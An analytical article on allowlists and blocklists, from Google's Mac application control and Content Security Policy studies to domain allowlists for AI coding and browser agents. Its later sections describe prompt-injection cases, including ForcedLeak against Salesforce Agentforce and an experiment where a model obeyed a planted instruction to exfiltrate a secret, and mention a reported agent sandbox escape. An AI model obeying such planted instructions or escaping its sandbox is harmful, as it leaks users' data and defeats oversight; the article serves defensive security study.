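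Google decided that it was too large for a central team to do this work, and Markowsky and White's slides describe maintaining allowlists as "not feasible at scale". Most of Google's Macs still block unlisted programs, which is possible because Google passed much of the approval work to the people requesting them.

*Peer reviewed 'allow' and 'deny' software installation decisions to enable scalable protection* (Suh and Saltonstall, 2021) describes the system, called Upvote. When Santa blocks an unknown program, the user sees a report from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and can vote to allow the program. Once enough colleagues have voted for it, those who voted can run it. If the votes reach a second, much higher threshold, everyone in the company can run it. A single vote calling the program malware suspends voting until an administrator has looked at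 it.

Employees might approve malware. The VirusTotal report is weakest against new malware, because an antivirus product that relies on known threats may miss it. But a program that tries to install itself while someone reads a web page still needs people to vote for it, and if a few employees approve malware by mistake, only their computers are exposed. This tradeoff seems worthwhile for a company with technically capable staff. Voting works less well for a specialist tool that only one person uses, because that person will need an administrator to allow it if the first threshold is above one vote.

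Software developers are harder to accommodate because each time they compile their code, they create a new program that isn't on the allowlist. Google lets an administrator approve a compiler, so that the programs it produces can run on the computer where they were compiled. Developers who still find the restrictions too onerous can ask to move to monitoring mode, where Santa blocks only known bad programs. North Pole Security, which sells allowlisting software, says that Google ran this approach on more than 100,000 Macs for over a decade "without breaking developer workflows". However, the exemptions that Suh and Saltonstall describe suggest that Google avoided breaking some developers' workflows by switching them to a blocklist.

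AI coding agents face the same difficulty, and may face it more often, because they can write and run new programs all day.

### What supports the official recommendations

Governments recommend application control. The Australian Signals Directorate calls it one of the most effective ways to protect a system and includes it in the Essential Eight, its short list of basic security measures. According to Microsoft's guide to the Essential Eight, all three of the scheme's maturity levels require application control on workstations. The second level adds internet-facing servers, and the third adds other servers.

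The Directorate's guidance gives no figure for how many attacks application control prevents. Sedgewick and colleagues say it can stop most malware from running and can be much better than antivirus software against unknown threats, but they cite no measurements for either claim. King and colleagues, like Ranum, prefer allowlists on the principle that legitimate programs are easier to list than harmful ones. Rollout accounts show that large organisations can operate under default-deny, but they don't compare the number of break-ins with how many would have happened without it.

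No controlled trial appears to have filled this gap, so the recommendations rest on expert judgement. A simple before-and-after comparison would reveal little about the allowlist's own effect, because a company that introduces one usually tightens its other defences too. Comparing Google's restricted Macs with its exempt ones wouldn't work either, because the exempt ones belong to people with unusual jobs.

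A proper trial of allowlists would be large but feasible. Suppose 5% of organisations suffer a serious break-in each year and an allowlist halves that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 900 organisations with the allowlist and 900 without. Malware infections on single computers are easier to study, because a single large company could run the trial. If 2% of computers are infected each year and the allowlist halves that, each group would need about 2,300 computers, or somewhat more because infections spread between computers.

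The case for application control is still stronger than the lack of trials might suggest. No trial is needed to show that a program matching no entry can't start if the enforcement works. It is uncertain, though, how many attacks depend on starting such a program.

Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend allowlists for high-risk computers where security outweighs convenience, but say that home and small-office machines generally can't use them because nobody manages those machines centrally. They find industrial control systems awkward because wrongly blocking a program could be dangerous, even though a factory controller runs only a few programs and its list is short.

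### Permitted programs that serve an attacker

Windows includes programs for administrators that change settings, schedule tasks, copy files and run scripts. Microsoft signs them, and most allowlists permit them. An attacker who gets into a computer, for instance with a stolen password, can often do a lot of damage with these programs alone. Security researchers call this living off the land. In the sets defined earlier, the attacker's launches of these programs belong to H ∩ A, the harmful requests that the allowlist covers.

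The best measurements of living off the land come from *Survivalism*, a 2021 study of Windows malware by Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues. The researchers collected 31.8 million samples and obtained VirusTotal reports on how about half of them behaved when run. They counted a sample if it used at least one legitimate program in a way that matched their definition of living off the land. On average, 9.41% of ordinary malware did so, ranging from 5.42% to 12.72% across the collections. The share was 26.26% for malware linked to advanced persistent threats, a term for skilled and often state-backed groups, and 2.05% in a collection of harmless programs.

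The study shows that attackers, especially the more skilled ones, find the built-in programs useful. These percentages do not measure how often attackers defeat allowlists, because the malware in the study was itself an unlisted program, and a working allowlist would have stopped most of it before it could use any other program.

In an article carried by The Hacker News (2025), the security company Bitdefender reported a much higher figure, with 84% of major attacks among 700,000 security incidents using legitimate tools already on the victims' systems. Bitdefender sells a product that restricts such tools, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But the two results are compatible, because Barr-Smith and colleagues counted malware files and Bitdefender counted attacks. A serious attack may involve many steps over several days, and it counts towards the 84% if any step uses a legitimate tool.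 Neither figure measures how many attacks could have succeeded with legitimate tools *alone*, which is what an organisation with an allowlist most needs to know.

It might seem simpler to watch for programs that use these tools and block them. The figures from Barr-Smith and colleagues show why that works badly. Malware was 4.6 times as likely as harmless software to use the tools (9.41% against 2.05%), but harmless software is far more common. If one new program in 1,000 is malicious, then the chance that a program using the tools is malicious is

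0.001 × 0.0941 / (0.001 × 0.0941 + 0.999 × 0.0205) ≈ 0.0046,

or about 1 in 220. The other 219 alarms would be false. The purposes overlap as well, since the most common use of the tools, in malicious and harmless software alike, was to run some other piece of code.

### Adding a blocklist to the allowlist

Microsoft's answer is to put block rules inside the allowlist. It publishes a list of legitimate programs that attackers can use to get around application control, which it compiled with the help of outside security researchers, as BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022) reported. Microsoft recommends blocking all of them except those that an organisation specifically needs. In Windows' newer system, a block rule overrides any rule that allows the same program. (Chrome does the reverse when a blocking entry and an allowing entry tie.)

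An administrator can therefore allow everything that Microsoft signs and then block a few of those programs. Microsoft's example for AppLocker is a rule that lets everyone run all Windows programs except the Registry Editor, which changes the system's settings. A block rule can also apply only to certain versions of a program. In *Application Control for Business, Schema Definition*, paulberg (2025), a Microsoft employee, recommends blocking old versions of a utility called BGInfo, which have a flaw that the latest version fixes.

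Blocking the listed programs can disrupt administrators' work, because many administrators use them every day. For example, paulberg recommends blocking PowerShell, which runs scripts and automates much of the work of managing Windows, unless a business needs it. Many businesses do need it, so they leave this weak point open. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019) advises organisations to test the rules first and apply them to programs that they don't use.

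The Essential Eight requires Microsoft's block rules only from maturity level two. An organisation at level one can therefore meet the scheme's requirements while its allowlist permits programs that Microsoft has named as ways to bypass allowlists. Permitting those programs is hard to justify if nobody in the organisation uses them, because blocking them would cause very little disruption.

The block rules have the usual weakness of a blocklist, but their task is much easier than Safe Browsing's because they only have to cover programs that the allowlist already permits. That set is finite and grows slowly, and researchers can examine it in advance. An agent's list of sites could combine rules in the same way, with one entry that permits a domain and a narrower one that blocks its upload page.

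Microsoft's file of block rules includes a rule that allows everything else, because without it the file would block every program when installed on its own. An administrator who merges the file into an existing allowlist has to remove that rule first. *App Control for Business*, Gain's practitioner's notes from 2026, warns that a careless merge turns the allowlist into a blocklist. Users are unlikely to report the mistake, because their programs will all work.

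### When an attacker gets hold of the trusted key

Publisher entries and trusted updaters save a lot of work by letting someone else decide what is safe. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that if an attacker compromises one of these trusted parties, the allowlist may fail to protect the computers that rely on it. They also warn that trusting too few parties will stop legitimate updates from working.

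In February 2013, Bit9, an American company that sold allowlisting software, announced that intruders had entered its network and used one of its code-signing certificates to sign malware. Bit9's products trusted files that carried the company's signature, so the malware could run on the computers they were meant to protect. The company said that three customers were affected, and admitted that it had failed to install its own product on a handful of computers in its network.

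The customers' allowlists worked as designed, since the files carried a valid Bit9 signature. A list of hashes would have blocked the files, because nobody had approved those particular files, but customers would also have had to approve every genuine Bit9 update. The Australian Signals Directorate's rule is that a publisher entry must also name the product, but this wouldn't have helped much, because a thief with the signing key can usually write any product name into a file before signing it.

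Bit9 revoked the certificate so that computers would stop trusting it. Revoking a certificate in effect adds it to a blocklist, and like the warnings about phishing sites, the revocation came after the first victims had been attacked.

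## What happened when websites listed their trusted script sources

Since the early 2010s, many websites have used allowlists of web domains to control which scripts run on their pages. An entry for a domain permits whatever that domain sends, just as a publisher entry on a program allowlist permits whatever that company signs. Researchers have tested these domain lists across much of the web, so the evidence on them is far better than the evidence on program allowlists. It is also directly relevant to agents, whose allowlists usually name domains too.

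### A second defence against injected scripts

Most web pages include scripts, small programs that the visitor's browser runs. A script on a shop's page can do nearly everything the visitor can do there, such as reading a saved address or placing an order. Suppose bowties.example publishes customer reviews, and someone submits a script as a review. If the shop's software fails to turn the script into harmless text, every visitor's browser will run it as though the shop had written it. This attack is called cross-site scripting.

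The main defence is to clean whatever users submit, but developers sometimes forget. Content Security Policy (CSP), which researchers proposed in 2010, is meant to limit the damage when they do. The site sends each visitor's browser a list of permitted sources along with the page, and the browser enforces it. The bow tie shop might send this policy:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
  default-src 'self';
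  script-src 'self' maps.example;
  object-src 'none';
  report-uri /blocked
```

The `default-src` line lets images, fonts and anything else without its own line load only from the shop's origin (its scheme, host and port). The `script-src` line permits scripts from the shop and from maps.example, which supplies a map of the shop's branches. The `object-src` line bans plug-ins such as Flash, which could also run scripts. The last line gives the address where the browser reports whatever it blocks.

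A `script-src` line also stops inline scripts, which are written in the page itself rather than in a separate file. The script in the review is inline, so the browser doesn't run it. If the reviewer links to a script on another server, the browser refuses to load it because it matches no entry in the list.

CSP is default-deny only for the types of content that a policy covers. If a policy has no `default-src` line and no line for plug-ins, the browser loads plug-ins from anywhere. A forgotten line therefore silently allows content from any source, which is the kind of error that Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults were supposed to prevent.

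### Why most policies failed

In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) searched a Google index of about 106 billion pages for Content Security Policies and found them on 1,680,867 hosts (the abstract's figure; the body gives 1,664,019). About a million of those hosts belonged to five e-commerce services, so the researchers counted each distinct policy once, which left 26,011.

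Of these, 22,425 enforced some limit on scripts, and 94.68% of that group were ineffective, meaning that an attacker who found a way to put markup into the page could still run a script. The figure doesn't show whether any of the sites had been attacked.

Careless settings alone were enough to make most of these policies ineffective. In 87.63% of them, the site had switched inline scripts back on with a setting called `unsafe-inline` and had no token or other safeguard to limit it, so the script in the bow tie review would have run. Site owners understandably did this because their pages were full of legitimate inline scripts, and removing them meant rewriting a lot of code. In addition, 21.48% of the policies had an entry that allowed scripts from any host.

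Weichselbaum and colleagues then excluded every policy with either of those faults. Only 2,437 remained, and automated checks could still bypass 51.05% of them.

| Result for the 2,437 stricter policies | Policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one listed domain served something an attacker could use | 1,015 | 41.65% |
| The only fault found was a missing rule for plug-ins | 229 | 9.40% |
| The checks found no bypass | 1,193 | 48.95% |

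Once site owners had avoided the obvious mistakes, the main problem was the domains they trusted. Of the 15 domains that sites listed most often for scripts, many of them Google's own, 14 had unsafe endpoints, meaning addresses whose responses an attacker could exploit. Two of the 14 were exploitable only if the policy also had another risky setting. Across all 26,011 policies, 75.81% had script lists that an attacker could bypass this way. The true figure is probably higher, since the researchers searched for only a few kinds of unsafe content.

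### How a trusted domain delivers an attacker's script

Many web services offer data in a format called JSONP. A page requesting the data puts the name of one of its own functions in the address, and the server replies with a script that starts with that name. If maps.example has such a service, the reviewer can link to it with malicious code in place of the function's name. The server copies the code into its reply, and the visitor's browser runs it because it came from maps.example.

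An attacker can also use AngularJS, a popular library for building web pages that carries out instructions in a page's text. If any listed domain hosts a copy, the attacker can load it and write the instructions into the review, even if the shop doesn't use AngularJS itself. Attackers can get around a program allowlist in a similar way, by using a permitted interpreter.

The JSONP service and the library are harmless on their own, so the owner of maps.example has little reason to remove them. They become dangerous when another site lists the domain, and the owner may not know about the listing. Removing JSONP services and AngularJS copies from the ten domains most useful to attackers wouldn't have helped much. Those ten were enough to bypass 68% of all the policies, but Weichselbaum and colleagues calculated that after that removal, the remaining domains would still have allowed attackers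 to bypass 66%.

The second version of CSP let sites permit a single folder or file on a domain. However, browsers stop checking the path if the request is redirected, because checking it could reveal private information about where the redirect led. An attacker who finds a suitable redirect on one listed domain can therefore load any file from another listed domain.

Long lists were much less safe than short ones. If each listed domain has an independent chance p of serving something unsafe, a list of n domains has at least one unsafe entry with probability

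1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length. If every bypass came from an unsafe listed domain, and each domain had the same independent chance of being unsafe, that chance would be about 22%. Real entries aren't independent, since the same popular domains appear on many lists, but the calculation shows roughly how quickly small risks add up. Even if the chance were 1% per domain, a list of 50 domains would have about a 40% chance of containing an unsafe one.

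### Years of upkeep

Roth, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Security Policy?*, used the Internet Archive's saved copies of 10,000 popular websites to follow their policies from 2012 to 2018. Of these sites, 449 had tested a content-restricting policy in report-only mode, where the browser records violations without blocking anything. More than half of the 449 never enforced any policy (the paper's introduction gives 251, and its detailed results give 233), and only 130 went on to enforce restrictions on content.

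Airbnb, one of the more persistent websites, began testing a list of 17 permitted script sites in November 2014. The list had 21 sites by late March 2015, but Airbnb then replaced it with a policy that permitted scripts from any HTTPS site. It enforced this loose policy on 1 May, switched it off on 9 May and restored it on 22 May. Over the next two and a half years, Airbnb changed the policy 222 times to add and remove hashes of its inline scripts, while still permitting scripts from any HTTPS site. In January 2018 it enforced a limited list, but withdrew it after three days. The list that lasted went live in March 2018, more than three years after the first test, and eventually had 33 sites.

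Listing trusted sources is difficult partly because a site doesn't control everything its pages load. An advertising script may fetch more scripts from domains the site's owner has never heard of, and those domains may be different next month. Roth and colleagues studied 63 sites that had stopped restricting content and found that the last policy before the change had blocked something on 15 of them. On nine of those 15, other companies' code was at least partly responsible.

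Entries can also become dangerous without anyone editing the list. Of the 373 sites that listed domains for scripts, 50 (13%) had at some point trusted one that an attacker might have been able to exploit:

- Fifteen sites listed domains whose registration had expired or that nobody had registered. Anyone could buy such a domain and inherit its place on the list, as security researchers later did with one on Salesforce's list for an AI agent.
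- Eleven sites had apparently mistyped a domain. The credit-reporting company Experian had "optmster.com" on its list for seven months.
- Twenty-six sites listed domains that led to private network addresses. An attacker on the same local network as a visitor could answer at such an address. Dropbox, which otherwise had an exemplary record, was exposed in this way for three months.

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, avoided most of this trouble by loading scripts from fewer places. It started in 2013 with five permitted sites, stopped using Google's analytics script, and moved its own scripts to a single subdomain, which became the only entry on its list. *Client-Side Security Reporting*, a page from Report URI, which sells monitoring for these policies, reports that GitHub still permits scripts from one hostname. Removing a dependency is more reliable than vetting it,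 but few sites can copy GitHub completely because many depend on advertising or payment scripts from elsewhere.

### Approving scripts instead of domains

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that sites should stop relying on domain lists to prevent cross-site scripting. They recommended approving individual scripts with a nonce, a random token that the site uses only once.

Each time the bow tie shop sends a page, its server generates a new token and puts it in the policy and in the tag of every script that the shop itself included. The browser runs only scripts whose tags have the right token. The reviewer can't guess it, so the browser refuses the script in the review, even if the script links to maps.example. In *Mitigate cross-site scripting (XSS) with a strict Content Security Policy (CSP)*, Weichselbaum recommends a token of at least 128 random bits. If a site reused a token, an attacker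 could read it from one page and use it on the next.

A hash can also approve a script, but only while the script's contents stay the same, whereas a nonce still works if they change. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) cites an earlier study of tens of thousands of domains, which found that only 3% of scripts had unchanging content.

Nonces alone would block any script that an approved script adds later, because the added script has no token. Weichselbaum and colleagues therefore introduced the `strict-dynamic` setting, which lets approved scripts load others. They tried it on Google Maps Activities, an application with four million monthly users. In 2015 its domain list needed five major changes and grew to 15 long entries, at least one of which still led to a JSONP service. The team then switched to nonces with the new setting, and had not changed the policy again by the time the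 paper appeared.

Unlike a domain list, the new method doesn't limit where scripts can come from. The token shows only that the site chose to include a script, not that the script is safe. If a supplier turns malicious, or an attacker breaks into its server, the shop will still put a valid token on the harmful script. With `strict-dynamic`, that script can then load more scripts from anywhere. An attacker may also find a way to insert code inside a script that already has a token.

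Google still uses domain lists to keep out unapproved suppliers, but doesn't count on them to stop cross-site scripting. *Google's Recipe for Scaling (Web) Security* (Weichselbaum, 2024) describes pages where a script needs both a valid token and a permitted source. By then, more than 900 of Google's web applications enforced nonce or hash policies, and Weichselbaum reports almost no exploitable cross-site scripting in the hundreds built with Google's hardened frameworks. Those frameworks include several other protections, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from nonces.

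### What websites use now

CSP has become common, but nonces have spread more slowly. For *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, Helme (2026) received responses from 819,002 popular sites, of which 170,057 (about 21%) sent a policy. Of those policies, 24.7% contained a nonce, 1.6% contained `strict-dynamic`, and 46.8% contained `unsafe-inline`. Helme runs Report URI, so he has a commercial interest in wider adoption, but his overall figure is close to the 21.9% of sites reported in *Security*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 report on the state of the web.

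HTTP Archive's figures are less encouraging. Among policies with a `script-src` line, about 92% contained `unsafe-inline`, 20% a nonce and 10% `strict-dynamic`. The two surveys cover different sites, and Helme's percentages include policies unrelated to scripts, such as those that only upgrade connections to HTTPS.

Current browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` when the policy also has a nonce, and many sites include it only for very old browsers. But if 92% of script policies have the setting and 20% have a nonce, at least 72% have it without a nonce. A few of those may be safe because they use hashes. Ten years after *CSP Is Dead*, the rest still let an injected inline script run.

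### Domains that agents read

An agent's list of permitted sites names domains, as a `script-src` line does. Whoever writes the list judges a domain by its owner's reputation, then accepts everything the domain sends, including material that the owner didn't write. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats prompt injection as a modern form of older injection attacks such as cross-site scripting. This seems right about the cause, since in both cases software mixes a stranger's input with trusted material and then acts on the mixture.

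Agents are easier to attack than the bow tie shop because the attacker doesn't first have to find a flaw. Someone who wants to exploit the JSONP service at maps.example needs a flaw in the shop's site that lets markup into its pages, whereas an agent reads ordinary reviews as part of its job. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) explains that cross-site scripting targets software with a strict syntax, while prompt injection targets how the model interprets meaning. The shop can disable a script by changing a few characters, but an English sentence has no equivalent characters to change. *Prismata* (2026) argues that no filter could be provably secure against planted instructions unless it removed all the content.

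Agents also lose a protection that browsers provide. Browsers separate material from different origins, so a script inside an advertisement's frame can't read the shop page that contains it. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out that these boundaries disappear when software flattens a page into a single text or image for a model.

The 94.68% failure rate does not apply to agents' lists, because many of the failures came from settings like `unsafe-inline`, which have no direct counterpart there. A browser also runs any script that gets past the policy, and that script can get around the policy's other restrictions. A model may ignore a planted instruction, and even when it obeys, the list still limits where it can go. A domain list is therefore more useful to an agent's operator as a limit on where data can go than as a guarantee about what the agent will read. Google similarly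 still uses domain lists to keep out suppliers, though it has given up on them as a defence against injection. The findings about upkeep apply more directly, since an expired or mistyped domain is just as dangerous on an agent's list.

The remedy is the hardest part to apply to agents. Nonces work because the shop knows which scripts it included, so a browser can reject all the others without the visitor missing anything. The shop could mark its own text in a similar way, and developers are working on marking content inside pages. But an agent checking whether a tie fades in the wash needs to read what strangers have written about it, and the mark can't force the model to treat their words only as information. Databases separate data from instructions with parameterised queries, but David C warns that prompt injection may never have an equally complete fix. A mark of origin also couldn't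 distinguish an honest review from a planted one, because both would come from customers.

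## Fixed lists of sites for AI agents

Most of the sites a coding agent needs are predictable. It downloads software packages, reads documentation and fetches code, usually from a few dozen well-known places. Companies that sell coding and workplace agents therefore tend to use a fixed list of permitted domains, written in advance and kept the same from one task to the next. The list mainly controls egress, the traffic leaving the agent's environment, so that a deceived agent can't send the user's data to a stranger's server.

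The agent usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet. Its requests go through a proxy, which checks each destination against the list. The sandbox must also restrict access to files. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a compromised agent could send out the user's private keys if there were no network limits, and could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access if there were no file limits. The list fails if any route out of the sandbox bypasses the proxy. Kahn (2026) reported such a failure at OpenAI that September in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

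### One request through GitHub's firewall

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a firewall for agents that run in the company's automated workflows. The agent runs in one container, and a proxy called Squid runs in another.

Network rules in the agent's container intercept the connection and send it to the proxy, even if the agent is configured to bypass proxies. The proxy then reads the host name without needing to decrypt anything, because the name is normally sent unencrypted when a connection opens.

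The proxy checks the blocklist first and refuses the request if api.github.com matches an entry. Otherwise it checks the allowlist, finds the host and opens the connection. If the host were on neither list, the proxy would refuse the request with a "403 Forbidden" error and record the attempt.

GitHub applies the blocklist first, so a block always overrides a permission. An administrator can permit all of example.com and still block internal.example.com, but can't block a whole domain except for one subdomain. Chrome's rules allow both because the most specific entry takes precedence. GitHub's order is less flexible, but conflicting entries will at worst stop some legitimate work.

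A second set of rules, on the host computer outside the container, drops web traffic that hasn't gone through the proxy, so the agent loses its connection if the proxy crashes. Someone with full control of the host could delete these rules. GitHub accepts that risk because such a person could already read the secrets that the firewall protects.

By default the proxy checks only the domain, so it can't distinguish one GitHub project from another. An optional setting decrypts the traffic so that entries can include paths, such as the path to a single organisation's code. This stops some programs from working, because they accept only a site's original certificate. Docker's sandboxes for agents also use a filtering proxy, and Docker warns that its filter doesn't inspect content either.

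### Default settings in coding and workplace agents

OpenAI and Anthropic chose different defaults for the coding agents they run on their own servers. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex has full internet access while setup scripts install software, but by default it has none once the agent takes over. A user who turns access on can start with an empty list of allowed domains, a preset list of 71, or no restriction. OpenAI says finding the right domains may take "some trial and error".

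Codex users can also restrict the agent to the request methods used for reading web pages. This stops it from submitting most forms or uploading files in the normal way. It doesn't reliably stop leaks, because a request to read a page can carry private data in its URL.

When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in the cloud, it can by default reach sites on a list of about 200 hosts and wildcards. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* calls this level "Trusted". Users can instead choose no access, full access, or their own list. Most traffic to GitHub goes through a separate proxy with much narrower rules. The proxy lets the agent upload code only to the branch it is working on, and limits its requests to GitHub's programming interface to projects the user attached to the session. An allowlist entry for github.com couldn't enforce either limit.

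| Product | Default network access | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, cloud | None after setup | Domains and request methods |
| Codex, user's computer | None | Turn access on, with or without a domain list |
| Claude Code, cloud | About 200 listed entries | No access, full access or a custom list |
| Claude Code, user's computer | No domain limit on commands, because the sandbox is off | Turn the sandbox on, with an empty list to start |
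| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub, plus a recommended list of software sources | Add entries, or turn off the list or the firewall |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Basic infrastructure sites | Add or block domains and named groups |
| AWS AgentCore Browser | Depends on the customer's policy files | Chrome's rules for web addresses |

The settings for agents on a user's own computer are easier to get wrong. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has one setting that turns on network access for commands and another that limits that access to listed domains. A user who changes only the first gives commands unrestricted network access.

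Claude Code's sandbox is off by default on a user's computer. Once the user turns it on, the list of allowed domains starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks for approval when a command needs a new one. A strict setting makes it block the domain instead of asking. The list covers only the commands the agent runs. Anthropic notes that it doesn't limit Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages, which has its own permission rules.

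If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. This lets a programmer keep working, but it is the opposite of a fail-safe default. A company that relies on the list should change that setting, and also the one that lets Claude Code retry a failed command outside the sandbox.

GitHub turns on a firewall and a recommended allowlist for Copilot, its coding agent. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to its proposed code change, listing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so an administrator can see which entry is missing from the allowlist. GitHub acknowledges that the firewall doesn't cover every process and that sophisticated attacks may get around it.

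Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a hosted browser for agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds support for Chrome policies and custom root CA* (2026) announced that customers could restrict this browser with the same policies that companies use for their employees' Chrome browsers. An administrator can therefore block every site and list exceptions. AWS's *Using browser enterprise policies* distinguishes managed policies, which nobody can override during a session, from recommended policies, which have lower priority.

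When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI limits the agent with an allowlist of expected destinations, a blocklist of unwanted ones, and human approval for unfamiliar domains. OpenAI doesn't have to decide in advance about every site on the web, but someone has to respond to the approval requests.

### An experiment with nine sets of defences

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared domain lists with several other defences. The agent used a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and had a secret in its prompt. The researchers asked it to summarise a web page containing a planted instruction to send the secret to an outside server, and ran each condition 30 times.

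Two of the defences were text in the prompt. One was a rule never to follow instructions from web content, and the other was a set of tags marking that content as untrusted. The remaining defences ran outside the model and checked the agent's requests.

| Defence | Runs with an attempt to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the prompt | 20 | 20 |
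| Tags around web content | 30 | 30 |
| Warning and tags | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| Blocklist of suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

With the allowlist in place, the model followed the planted instruction every time, but the data never got out. This result was almost guaranteed because the list had only four entries and the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not among them. Lan and colleagues point out that a real attacker could use a hacked legitimate site or a redirect on a trusted one. They didn't measure how much useful work a list of four domains would prevent.

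The blocklist did equally well, but probably only because the study's attacks sent data to a path named "collect", one of the five words it blocked in the path of an address. An attacker could get past it by using a path without those words.

I would give little weight to the results for the two filters that looked for words and random text. Both acted on requests the model had already made, so it is hard to see how they could have cut the number of attempts from 30 to 7 or 0. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking text when it is being monitored, but they don't explain how it would know.

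A larger model might resist more of the planted instructions, with or without a warning, so the figures for prompt defences may be too pessimistic for current agents. The allowlist's result depends on whether the attacker can find a useful destination on the list, regardless of the model, and this is more likely with 200 entries than with four.

### Tasks that need several sites

A longer list also has an obvious benefit, which is that the agent can finish more of its tasks. Suppose a task needs five sites, and each is on the list with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The agent can finish only if all five are listed, which happens with probability

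0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

A list that covers 90% of the sites an agent needs therefore supports only 59% of five-site tasks and 35% of ten-site tasks. To support 90% of five-site tasks, the list would have to cover 97.9% of the sites.

In practice, sites aren't listed independently of one another. A Python programmer needs both pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, and a list with one usually has the other. If the five sites were always listed or missing together, the agent could finish 90% of the tasks. In the worst case, where no task lacks more than one site, it could finish only 50%. Grouping related sites into a single entry moves the result closer to 90%. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes named groups, such as one for everything that Python packages need, and recommends them over individual domains.

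A missing site doesn't always end a task, either, since the agent may find the same file or fact elsewhere.

Web traffic is very concentrated, so a modest list might seem to be enough. A few sites, such as Google and YouTube, receive a large share of all visits. Popularity roughly follows Zipf's law, under which the tenth-ranked site, for example, gets a tenth as many visits as the first. The figures below are based on two crude assumptions, that the web consists of a million sites that follow this law exactly and that an agent's tasks need each site in proportion to its visits.

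| Sites on the list | Share of visits covered | Five-site tasks the agent can finish |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 52% | 4% |
| Top 10,000 | 68% | 15% |
| Top 100,000 | 84% | 42% |

Under these assumptions, covering 90% of visits takes about 237,000 sites. One person spending ten minutes on each would need roughly 20 years to vet them, and many of the early decisions would be out of date by then.

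An agent's task often depends on a rarely used site. Someone who wants a bow tie, a parking permit from a small town or the opening hours of a village museum needs one particular site, and a list of popular sites won't include it. Similarly, Anthropic warns users of a scientific literature search tool that some full-text downloads will fail on networks with a fixed allowlist, because each article's free copy may be on a different host.

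Fixed lists suit coding agents because programmers share much of their infrastructure. For more varied work, Chrome and OpenAI compute lists for each task or request. The other common solution is to ask the user about each unlisted site. An agent that does 40 tasks a day and visits five sites per task would ask roughly 20 times a day if its list covered 90% of those sites. Lan and colleagues doubt that users could answer well, since users usually can't tell whether a request presented as a connectivity check is genuine.

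### Browser agents for the general public

A browser agent for the general public has to work on nearly any site, so its developers usually start from default-permit, which allows every site that isn't specifically blocked. *Building Browser Agents* names several public browser agents from 2025, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome.

When Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it blocked some categories of risky sites, including financial services, adult content and pirated material. It also let users grant or withdraw the agent's access to individual sites. The blocked categories form a blocklist by subject, with the same vague boundaries that caused problems for filters in schools and libraries. The permissions amount to an allowlist that users write as they use the agent.

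This arrangement solves most of the coverage problem. A user can give the agent access to an obscure bow tie shop with one click, even if Anthropic has never heard of the shop. But the user may have found the shop only a minute earlier and may be inclined to trust it because they want to buy the tie.

Blocking categories of sites also can't protect the sites people most want their agents to use. Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that text hidden in a web page could make Comet fetch a one-time password from the user's email. Few people would want an assistant that couldn't open their email, so a developer can hardly block email sites.

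*Building Browser Agents*, whose author founded a company that makes a browser agent, concludes that developers should build specialised agents with limits enforced in code. An agent that only files expense claims could work with a short allowlist, but its owner would need another agent for other tasks, such as buying a tie.

### Old entries and broad ones

In September 2025 Noma Security described an attack it named ForcedLeak on Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building workplace agents. Salesforce used a Content Security Policy to limit which outside domains its pages could contact. One of the allowed domains had expired, and Noma's researchers bought it for about $5.

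The researchers hid instructions in the description field of a form of the kind that companies put on their websites for potential customers. Salesforce stored the text as an ordinary sales lead. When an employee later asked the agent about the lead, the agent also followed the hidden instructions. It collected other customer data and put it in the address of an image on the expired domain. Because the domain was still on the list, the request for the image went through and the data reached the researchers' server.

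Salesforce recovered the domain and began restricting Agentforce's output to a list of trusted addresses. This is a sensible fix, but the new list needs the same care as the old one. Expiry is easy to check because registration dates are usually public. A short script could check every domain on a list each night and warn the list's maintainer a month before one lapses.

Copilot's warnings show which entries are missing from a list, but not which ones agents no longer need. Both OpenAI's preset list and Anthropic's Trusted list still include rubyforge.org, the domain of a code-sharing site that closed in 2014. A coding agent is unlikely to need it, though the site's closure doesn't mean that anyone can buy the domain. An administrator could use the proxy's log to find and remove entries that no agent has used for three months, then restore an entry if somebody complains.

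Removing an entry from a policy file may not be enough to protect an existing browser. AWS's browser service reads its policy files only when a customer creates a browser or starts a session, and AWS says it doesn't pick up later changes. If an administrator had put an expired domain in a browser's managed policy, deleting it from the file would leave that browser unprotected, and the administrator would have to create a new browser from the corrected file.

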